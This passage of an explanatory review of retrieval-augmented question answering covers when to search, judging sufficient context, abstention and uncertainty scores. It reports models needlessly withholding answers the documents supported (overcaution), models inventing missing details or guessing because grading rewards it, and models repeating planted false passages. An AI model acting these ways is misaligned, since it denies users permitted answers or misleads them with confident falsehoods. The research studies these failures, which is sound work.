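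Dey and colleagues haven't yet tested the two probes. In a preliminary experiment, they used semantic entropy and another existing score to trigger retrieval for Llama 2 7B on Google search questions. Semantic entropy improved results by 5.9% over no retrieval and 3.3% over constant retrieval. This supports selective retrieval for an old, small model, but it doesn't show that the probes can tell a gap from a conflict. Training the probes also requires counts from the model's training text, which developers of commercial models rarely release.

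### Confidence routing with commercial models

Sah and colleagues tested a retrieval trigger that works with models whose internals are hidden. They used 3,000 questions, 500 from each of six sets, and one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The service they used to access the models labelled them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

The model first gives a provisional answer and a stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the confidence is below a threshold, the system retrieves up to five passages and asks the model again. Otherwise, it returns the provisional answer. Sah and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate questions and fixed them before the test. The best values were 0.9 for Claude and 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, so the latter two skipped retrieval only when they stated complete certainty.

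Each model answered each question under three policies: no retrieval, constant retrieval and confidence routing. The researchers also used the answers from the first two policies to calculate what random routing and a perfect choice would have scored. For each model and question set, random routing sent the same number of questions to retrieval as confidence routing did.

| Policy | Mean F1 | Tokens per question | Passages per question |
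|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.401 | 529 | 0 |
| Constant retrieval | 0.467 | 1,202 | 4.97 |
| Random routing | 0.459 | 1,037 | 3.93 |
| Confidence routing | 0.483 | 1,540 | 3.95 |
| Perfect choice (oracle) | 0.523 | 1,055 | 3.97 |

Confidence routing had the highest score of the three policies the researchers ran, and it used 20.4% fewer passages than constant retrieval. But it used 28.2% more tokens, because most questions required two calls to the model. The token counts for random routing and the oracle leave out the tokens needed to decide whether to retrieve.

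The models' stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.43 and 0.53. GPT-5.5 stated an average confidence of 85%, but only 36% of its final answers matched the reference exactly. Exact matching rejects some correct answers that are worded differently, so the true gap is probably smaller.

Retrieval improved the answer in 35.4% of cases, and uncertainty predicted these cases with an AUROC of 0.628. That is better than chance, but a system relying on it would still often retrieve when retrieval doesn't help and fail to retrieve when it would.

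The advantage over constant retrieval was also uneven. Confidence routing scored higher in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, but only three differences remained significant after correction for the number of statistical tests. Two favoured routing, with GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions (the set of Google searches) and Claude on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages). The third favoured constant retrieval, which scored 0.415 with Gemini on Natural Questions, compared with 0.368 for routing.

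One of the two wins can't be due mainly to routing. The system sent at least 95.8% of GPT-5.5's questions to retrieval in every set. On Natural Questions, it skipped retrieval for six of 500 questions, which could raise the mean F1 by at most 0.012, but the reported gain was 0.034. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it skipped none, so routing should have been equivalent to always retrieving, yet it scored 0.015 higher. This difference is almost as large as the study's average advantage of 0.016, and may come from differences between the prompts or chance variation between runs.

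The same problem affects the comparison with random routing, which confidence routing won in 17 of 18 combinations. A fairer test would use the same set of answers for every policy, as Sah and colleagues did when they examined how the threshold affects results. Gemini is the most informative case because it skipped retrieval often. With the threshold at 1.0, it retrieved for 62.6% of questions and had an F1 of 0.500. The published averages for constant retrieval also come to 0.500, and random routing at Gemini's search rates would give about 0.484. Gemini's confidence therefore identified questions that needed a search better than chance, and using it avoided more than a third of the searches but didn't improve on the quality of constant retrieval.

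The document collections came from the same benchmarks as the questions and held only 6,299 to 17,687 passages each, so the right passage was easier to find than it would be among millions of web pages or hospital records. However, the search program only matched words, and a modern one might have made constant retrieval perform better.

### Whether to retrieve every time

When errors are costly, even a small gain in accuracy can pay for a search. With the values used earlier, where a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and a search costs k, retrieving is better than answering from memory if:

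gain in accuracy > k / (1 + c)

With k = 0.3, retrieval has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points to be worthwhile when c = 9, and by more than 20 when c = 0.5. A medical system therefore has much less reason than a trivia app to skip searches. But when errors are more harmful, retrieval that lowers accuracy also does more damage, so this argument supports always retrieving only if the documents and the search program are good.

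Moskvoretskii and colleagues also studied 1,659 factual questions from users of a commercial system, with ratings of how useful the answers were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.442 without retrieval and 0.736 with constant retrieval. Perfect decisions about when to search would have raised it only to 0.743, but would have required a search for just 48% of questions, so more than half of the searches could in principle be skipped. Using average token entropy to decide led to searches for 42% of questions, but the average rating fell to 0.601.

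Retrieving for every question also protects against the confident errors that uncertainty triggers miss, including answers based on facts that have changed since training. It gives a doctor or lawyer a document to check, which is useful even when the model would have answered correctly without it.

Selective retrieval makes more sense for well-known facts, where passages add little and can mislead. Retrieving for every question lowered Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA from 0.756 to 0.742 and Claude's from 0.606 to 0.599. Selective retrieval also helps when searches are slow or expensive, or often return poor passages. When the passages are poor, though, the results from *Decide Then Retrieve* suggest that improving the search may help more than adding a trigger.

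For doses, statutes and other facts that an authoritative document settles, a system should probably retrieve however confident the model is. It can still write a closed-book answer first and compare it with the answer based on the documents. Dado and colleagues' most accurate predictor of the benefit of retrieval needed both answers, and avoiding a serious error matters much more than saving the computation for a second answer. If the two answers disagree, the system shouldn't automatically prefer the one based on the documents, because they may be out of date or concern a different kind of patient.

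## Judging the answer after retrieval

Retrieved documents often change a model's answer, so a confidence score taken before the search may describe an answer the system no longer gives. The system therefore has to decide again after retrieval whether to answer, search further or abstain.

For the cefepime question, a search might return the current label, which the model can use to work out a dose. It might return only a description of how the drug works, in which case the system should search again or decline to answer. It might also return an old hospital handbook with a dose that is now known to be too high. The handbook is the most dangerous result because it looks as useful as the label.

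### What counts as sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define "enough evidence" precisely in *Sufficient Context*. A question and its retrieved text have sufficient context if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. A plausible answer only has to be of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, because a working system has no answer key and couldn't apply a definition that required a true answer. Under this definition, the old handbook counts as sufficient context.

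Retrieved text is sufficient only if a reader can answer the question from it without guessing. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to identify Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is enough. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by hand to test whether a model could make this judgement. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched 93.0% of the labels when its instructions included one worked example and 87.0% when they didn't. Checking whether the text contained the known right answer matched 80.9%, and this check needs an answer key.

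The rater made eight mistakes on 115 cases, an accuracy of 93%. Its true error rate could be as high as 12% by the Clopper–Pearson method described earlier. In four of the eight mistakes, the rater wrongly accepted a text as sufficient, which is the more harmful error when a wrong answer has serious consequences.

### Answers without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues then used the rater to sort about 1,450 questions from three sets. In one set, Musique, each question takes two to four facts to answer, and the supplied text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

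The models abstained less once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since a model with the right document has no reason to abstain. Worryingly, the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient. Even when it was sufficient, wrong answers were usually more common than abstentions. Some of these errors occurred because the model failed to combine facts from several passages, or because the source conflicted with the benchmark's reference answer.

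Yet the models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. They had learned many of the answers in training. In other cases, the text supplied one missing fact, or the question was yes-or-no, so a guess would be right half the time. In a few cases, the rater had made a mistake.

Whether a system should abstain on all such questions depends on how serious an error would be. For minor errors, the threshold worked out earlier was 33%, and even the lowest of these success rates is high enough for the system to answer. The threshold for serious errors was 90%, so the system should withhold these answers unless another signal can identify the reliable ones.

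### Combining sufficiency with confidence

The method that Joren and colleagues propose uses the model's confidence as that other signal. It works as follows:

1. The model answers with the retrieved text and rates its own confidence. For open models, the researchers used P(True), averaged over repeated samples. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.
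2. A smaller rater labels the text sufficient (1) or insufficient (0). It reads long texts in pieces and accepts the whole text if any piece is sufficient.
3. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past answers of known correctness, combines the two into one score.
4. The system abstains if the score is below a threshold.

The regression computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability:

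weighted sum = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × sufficiency

If b₂ is positive, an answer needs less confidence to pass when the retrieved text is sufficient. An answer from memory can still pass if the model is confident enough, whereas a rule based on sufficiency alone would reject it.

Combining sufficiency with confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone at the same coverage. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10 points for Gemma 2 27B at its strictest thresholds and over 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. On Musique, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, sufficiency had a weight of zero in the regression and there was no gain.

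The rater that reads the text in pieces is less reliable on questions that need several facts. If one piece contains a patient's creatinine clearance and another the dosing table, neither is sufficient alone, but together they are. A more capable rater that reads everything at once would avoid this problem.

### Newer models and needless abstention

These models all date from 2024. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) also reports made-up answers when the text is insufficient, but it again uses Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two other benchmarks cover newer models, but their questions and scoring differ, so they are not direct replications.

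*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text, then used language models to damage the question or the text in 176 ways. Examples include deleting a necessary fact, adding a contradiction or asking about a company division that doesn't exist. Mild changes left the question answerable, while stronger ones made abstention the right choice. The tested model had to either answer or abstain and give a code that identified the problem.

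Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single document, abstaining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that required it. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models abstained, because a model that abstained but gave the wrong reason received no credit. For example, GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3% of the single-document cases that required it, but gave the right reason in 54.1%.

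GPT-4o achieved this by abstaining far too often, including on more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. That rate wouldn't apply to ordinary questions, because the benchmark's answerable cases contain flaws meant to make a model hesitate. Stated confidence was little help, because across the models more than 73% of responses came with the highest possible confidence, although only 40% to 69% were correct.

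Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, measured needless abstention on more ordinary business questions, such as finding a price in a table or working out a company's earlier ranking. They invented the companies and products so that no model could answer from memory. There were 54 answerable questions and 60 that called for abstention, each in Japanese and in English translation. Averaged over the two languages, the results for five of the 15 models were:

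| Model | Abstained although the documents had the answer | Correct when abstention was called for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 82.5% |

Caution alone doesn't explain these differences. Llama abstained needlessly about three times as often as GPT-5 and still did much worse in cases where it should have abstained, probably because its basic comprehension of the documents was poor.

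Claude handled five more of the 120 abstention cases correctly than GPT-5 did, but withheld 21 more of the 108 answers that the documents supported. If half of a system's questions lack evidence and the two models are otherwise equally accurate, Claude is the better choice only when a wrong answer does more than about 4.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. With so few questions, though, the difference of five could easily be chance. Claude's rate of needless abstention was also higher in English (37.0%) than in Japanese (14.8%), so a team should measure the rate in its own language and on its own documents.

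Some needless abstentions came from how the documents were prepared. When a table was too long for one passage, the researchers split it and shuffled the pieces. Even with the column headings repeated in each piece, nearly all the models failed to find the relevant figures, and they often abstained although the answer was there. Keeping a dosing table in one piece may therefore help more than changing the threshold.

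### One passage with a wrong answer

A check for sufficient context would accept the old handbook, since it contains a definite dose. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how models behave in this situation with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It puts the same questions to a model with five passages of varying quality:

| Condition | The five passages | Right behaviour |
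|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All contain the answer | Answer |
| Degraded | Three contain the answer; two are related but don't | Answer |
| Missing | All are related, but none contains the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One supports a wrong answer; four are related but have no answer | Abstain |

A program made each misleading passage by replacing the right answer in a genuine passage with a wrong answer of the same type. In a passage about the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for instance, it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer and left the rest unchanged, including the singer's birthplace.

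Setiawan used 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, and could make a clean replacement for 532 of them. The three models, Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Setiawan instructed them to answer only from the passages and to abstain if the passages lacked enough information.

When the evidence was missing, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When they were given a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

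The average combines very different results from the two question sets. The models answered about 63% of the misleading cases from Natural Questions but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a false name in a HotpotQA passage often breaks the link to the next fact, so the model detects the inconsistency. A wrong dose in an otherwise correct guideline would be more like the Natural Questions cases, because the rest of the text may not contradict it.

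The task itself partly explains these errors. The models were instructed to use only the passages and to abstain if information was lacking, and a passage naming Anne Archer does contain an answer. The models also knew few of the answers, getting only 12.0% of the questions right without documents. A reader who has never heard of Tami Lynn couldn't tell from that passage alone that the name is wrong either, because catching such an error takes information from outside the passage.

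### Checking the documents against memory

The model's own memory is the cheapest outside source. Setiawan tested a conflict check that uses it:

1. The model answers from the passages. If it abstains, so does the system.
2. The model answers the question again without any passages and states its confidence from 0 to 100.
3. If it abstains this time or gives a confidence below 50, the system keeps the answer from the passages.
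4. Otherwise, the system compares the two answers. It keeps the answer from the passages if their F1, the measure of word overlap, is at least 0.8, and abstains if it is lower.

A second version replaces the comparison in step 4 with a separate model that checks whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. The system abstains if one does. The table shows averages over the three models and both question sets. The third column covers questions that the model had answered correctly from supportive passages when told to abstain if information was lacking, so the row for that instruction is zero by definition.

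| Approach | Answered with a misleading passage | Correct answers withheld with supportive passages | All questions answered with supportive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 0.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if information is lacking | 41.6% | 0% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 5.3% | 78.5% |
| Conflict check on the two answers | 13.3% | 49.8% | 33.4% |
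| Conflict check on the passages | 14.0% | 31.0% | 54.7% |

Asking the model to reason first changed little, because it still reasoned about whether the passages contained enough information, which they did. The conflict checks prevented most of the misleading answers, but the first check also withheld half of the correct ones.

Retrieval is most valuable when the model's memory is wrong and the documents are right, but a check that withholds answers when the two conflict would also withhold these correct answers. If a regulator lowers a dose after the model's training, the check would withhold the new dose because the model confidently remembers the old one. Using word overlap to detect conflicts makes this worse, because the check can treat the same dose in different words as a conflict.

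Whether the check is worth using therefore depends largely on how often documents mislead the model. If 2% of questions bring up a misleading passage, the check would prevent about six misled answers per 1,000 questions. On the other 980, it would withhold about half of the correct answers, along with some wrong ones, a trade-off few organisations would accept.

A conflict is more useful as a reason to look further. The system could search a second source, compare the dates of the documents or show a pharmacist both doses. Setiawan also suggests a second, independent search but didn't test one.

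The check does little when the model has no answer from memory to compare with the retrieved one. Phi-4-mini abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA questions without documents, so the check reduced its misleading answers only from 13.6% to 13.0%. The check also fails when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage, for example when the passage comes from an old handbook and the model was trained on old handbooks.

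### Whether stronger models resist false documents

GRAB-RAG includes no large models. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. The researchers wrote a short reference article for every question in the full test and made 12 faulty versions of each. Some versions gave a wrong answer in an authoritative tone or contradicted the right one. Others had wrong numbers but kept the right answer, or replaced the useful content with filler on the same subject.

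Documents with false claims did much more harm than uninformative ones, because a model can still answer from memory when a document doesn't help. False claims turned between 25% and 72% of the answers that had been correct with clean documents into wrong ones. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 42.3% without documents, 98.6% with clean ones and 27% with false ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The 98.6% score isn't typical of RAG, since the articles came from the exam questions themselves and stated the answers.

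How much a model knew without documents didn't predict how well it withstood false ones. So a hospital can't assume a more knowledgeable model will be safer with a flawed document collection, and has to test this separately. Yang and colleagues also found that tests that mix clean and faulty documents don't show the worst case, because a correct document can offset a false one.

RAGStress measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how often a strong model would abstain when it suspects an error. The 41.6% from GRAB-RAG shouldn't be applied to models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which know far more and may notice more mistakes. But knowing more can't help a model notice mistakes about a hospital's own protocols or about changes made after its training, because it has nothing to check them against.

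### When the documents disagree

A misleading passage is easier to catch if another passage contradicts it. Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of texts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a search on vitamin D that returns a 2010 guideline recommending 400 IU a day and a 2020 one recommending 600 to 800 IU. An ordinary system passes both to the model, which may give either figure without mentioning the other.

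*ConflictRAG* adds a step that looks for such contradictions before the model answers. A small classifier examines the passages first, and a language model rereads only selected cases. The detector was right 90.8% of the time, and the two stages together cost 62% less. It also distinguishes factual conflicts from differences of opinion and changes over time, because each needs a different response. For vitamin D, the newer guideline probably replaces the older one. If two current guidelines disagreed, the model should show both.

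Accepting the answer that most retrieved passages support is risky. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that repeating a claim in different words can override the answer a model would otherwise give, and that this repetition can influence the model more than varied evidence does. Five websites that copied the same outdated dose could therefore outweigh the regulator's correction.

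Scores based on the answer itself can miss a conflict entirely. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a filter from three measures, each between 0 and 1. A is the agreement among three sampled answers, P is how stable the answer is when the question is reworded, and C is the share of its words that appear in the supplied text. The filter blocks an answer if its support deficit exceeds 0.55:

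support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

The filter let GPT-4o answer seven of ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other. The model had picked one source and consistently repeated that source's answer in words taken from the text. Even fairly weak values pass, since A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26 give a deficit of 0.54, just under the limit.

A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was inadequate worked better here. GPT-4o-mini, which had also answered seven of the ten under the filter, answered none with the instruction. This is consistent with GRAB-RAG, because here the model was given both sources and could detect the contradiction, whereas nothing in GRAB-RAG's other passages exposed the planted error. However, the instruction also led both models to abstain on one of the ten answerable questions. These were short, artificial cases with old models, so the exact rates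 mean little.

### Why uncertainty scores mislead after retrieval

Stable answers copied from a document also affect the standard uncertainty scores. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five rules, or axioms, for how a good score should change when a model receives documents. The rules assume that the documents are true and don't contradict each other. The last column shows how often semantic entropy followed each rule for Llama 2 7B on PopQA:

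| The answer after retrieval | What the documents do | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Support it | Fall | 72% |
| Stays the same | Contradict it | Rise | 32% |
| Changes | Support the new answer and contradict the old one | Fall | 94% |
| Changes | Support the old answer and contradict the new one | Rise | 29% |
| Stays the same | Have nothing to do with the question | Stay about the same | Not measured as a share |

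Semantic entropy usually fell after retrieval, whether or not it should have. When retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model became less uncertain in about 70% of cases. None of the seven scores the researchers tested on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B followed all five rules.

Irrelevant documents also reduced uncertainty. For Mistral, one measure of how much ten sampled answers differed fell from 0.48 without documents to 0.05 with irrelevant ones, almost as low as the 0.03 with the right document. Llama 2's predictive entropy fell only from 1.29 to 1.11 with irrelevant documents. It hardly changed on questions where the model kept its original answer, so the drop must have come from questions where irrelevant text led the model to a different answer.

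A threshold chosen for closed-book answers is too lenient after retrieval. Going by Llama 2's averages, a system that abstains when predictive entropy is above 1.2 would withhold a typical closed-book answer but give a typical answer based on irrelevant documents. Engineers should set a separate threshold for answers with documents and calibrate it on questions that went through the same search.

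Recalibration alone doesn't improve the ranking of the answers. To do that, Soudani and colleagues multiply the original uncertainty by a factor that depends on the documents. Let E be how closely the answers with and without documents agree, R₁ how well the documents support the answer without them, and R₂ how well they support the answer with them, all from 0 to 1. With the weights chosen for the best version, which uses a small fact-checking model to measure support, the formula is:

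corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.05E − 0.05R₁ − 0.90R₂) × original uncertainty

If the documents support neither answer and the two answers differ, the factor is 1.20, so uncertainty rises by a fifth. If the documents fully support an unchanged answer, the factor is 0.20. Nearly all the weight is on R₂, so the correction mainly measures whether the documents support the final answer. The correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions.

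The correction depends on the assumption that the documents are true. If a model changes its answer to match a false passage, the documents fully support the new answer and not the old one, so the factor is 0.30 and the uncertainty falls by 70%. The correction helps when the evidence is irrelevant or the model misreads it, but it makes a planted error look more reliable.

### Varying the searches as well as the answers

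Ten samples based on the same five passages can't show whether a different search would have led to another answer. This is a bigger problem for systems that reason and search in several steps, because one poor search can send everything that follows in the wrong direction. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, developed a method called R2C for such systems. After the system has produced its answer in the normal way, R2C goes back and disturbs the process:

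1. It picks one of three changes at random. It can reword a search query, have the model treat the documents found so far as unhelpful and search again, or have the model check the final answer against a summary of the documents.
2. It applies a changed query or a renewed search at a random step, and the answer check at the end.
3. The system continues from there until it reaches an answer, which may take further searches.
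4. R2C repeats this, ten times in the main tests. The confidence score is the share of the new answers that match the original one.

The researchers tested R2C with Qwen2.5 7B in five systems, including Search-R1, on 500 questions from each of three sets. R2C's average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.767 for P(True), 0.743 for ordinary repeated sampling and 0.575 for semantic entropy. With GPT-4o-mini in three of the systems, R2C reached 0.835 and the next best method 0.742. R2C with three disturbed runs, which took about 700 tokens, matched the two best sampling methods with ten runs and 1,700 tokens.

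Using R2C to decide when to abstain led to the right decision on 80.3% of questions, against 75.4% for the next best method. A decision was right if the system gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. But the systems answered only 28% of the questions correctly on average, so always abstaining would have been right 72.0% of the time. On Musique, the hardest set, R2C barely improved on always abstaining, with 87.4% against 87.2%.

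R2C might also help against misleading passages. It retrieved about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 for ordinary repeated sampling, so it has a better chance of finding one that contradicts a false claim. The researchers didn't test this, since they searched a copy of Wikipedia without planted errors. If every document in a hospital's collection gives the old dose, rewording the search won't find the new one.

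## Why models guess, and how they are trained to abstain

The systems described so far mostly rely on something outside the model to decide when to abstain, such as a threshold on a score or a check on the documents. A model can also decline by itself, by writing "I don't know", but it often answers instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

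### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a chance p of being right, it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever p is above zero, even if the model is picking a birthday at random and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

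Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40, gets 4 right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 wrong answers. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, which favours models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

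*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

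This shows that guessing raises test scores, but not that the scoring causes models to guess. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues provide some direct evidence in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They trained three small and medium-sized models with two different rewards, one that treated wrong answers and abstentions alike and one that penalised wrong answers. They then scored every model with a penalty for errors, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B scored 0.034 after training with the penalty and about −0.133 after training without it. All three models scored higher on both sets of questions when trained with the penalty, so the reward changes how much a model guesses.

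### Why models have wrong answers to give

Grading explains why a model doesn't abstain, but not why it produces plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce them even if its training text had no errors. Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one.

Take a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. An error that passes this test has a probability above 1/E of appearing in the model's own writing, but it makes up only 1/(2E) of the test set. Each such mistake therefore counts at least twice as much in writing as in sorting. With V for the number of valid statements, the full result is:

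error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements it rates above 1/E and how often those statements occur in the training text. Learning to predict text tends to keep δ small. For birthdays, V/E is also small, since each person has 364 wrong dates. If a model sorts 20% of birthday statements wrongly, it should write false ones about 40% of the time.

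Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text is the approximate minimum for the model's error rate on them. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

These limits apply to a model that has only learned to predict text. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know". This moves its output away from the training text and increases δ, so the proof doesn't show that false answers are inevitable in a finished product.

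### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model how the test punishes errors. The instructions give a confidence target t and explain that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses:

penalty = t / (1 − t)

Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t. This reverses the earlier calculation of the cost-based threshold, because it sets the penalty from a chosen threshold. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. One passage of the 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the 2026 version uses 3.

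Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and the American SAT once did it. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty, and that existing benchmarks should use it. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how often it answers, so one model can do best under every grading scheme. Otherwise, some schemes favor a model that answers less often and others favor one that answers more. Separate tests for made-up facts have had little influence, because a developer's model can do badly on them and still lead the main rankings.

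The 2026 paper tests the idea with four models and a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores without and with this safeguard:

| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
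|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the safeguard lowers for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For Gemini, the safeguard cut right answers from 71% to 61% of questions, but it also cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%.

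The second column shows that a penalty is enough to reverse this result, even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised the score every model got without the safeguard, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.18. The third column is less convincing as evidence for the safeguard. Abstaining can't help when there is no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

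A stated penalty can't correct a model that overestimates its chances of being right. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Kalai and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model could do well on tests that state one and still guess as readily about a drug dose as about a film. A hospital could get around this by putting a confidence target in the system's standing instructions. But a single target treats all wrong answers alike, so a dose that is 5% too high would be penalised as heavily as one that is ten times too high.

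Retrieval doesn't remove the problem either. When a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

A model can't answer some questions, however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg/kg. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned.

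AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack necessary details, while others rest on a false premise, ask about something nobody knows or depend on recent events. The unanswerable science and mathematics problems are existing problems with everything before the final question deleted. AbstentionBench counts any response that avoids a definite answer as an abstention, including a request for details.

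In tests of 20 models, results ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost no abstentions on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Across Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to how often they abstained when they should.

Models trained to reason at length were worse at abstaining. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1 abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The drop extended to mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets, and letting the models reason longer generally made it worse. The models often noted in their reasoning that something was missing, but then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer.

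The 24% figure covers only two reasoning models, both now old, and the small model used to identify abstentions was 88% accurate. But more recent work supports the result. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering.

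Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to notice that information was missing. The rest often went into repeated attempts at a solution. They therefore designed a reward for stopping sooner, called SURE. If the reasoning has n sentences and first mentions the missing information in sentence k, the reward is:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

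Suppose a model mentions in sentence 10 of its reasoning that the dog's weight is missing. Its reward is 0.63 if it abstains after 40 sentences and 0.92 if it abstains after 12. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing information later, but the researchers found that this didn't happen.

After training, four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters abstained on more of the unanswerable questions. The average increase was 17.5 percentage points according to the results section, but the abstract gives 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the models' reasoning became 44% shorter.

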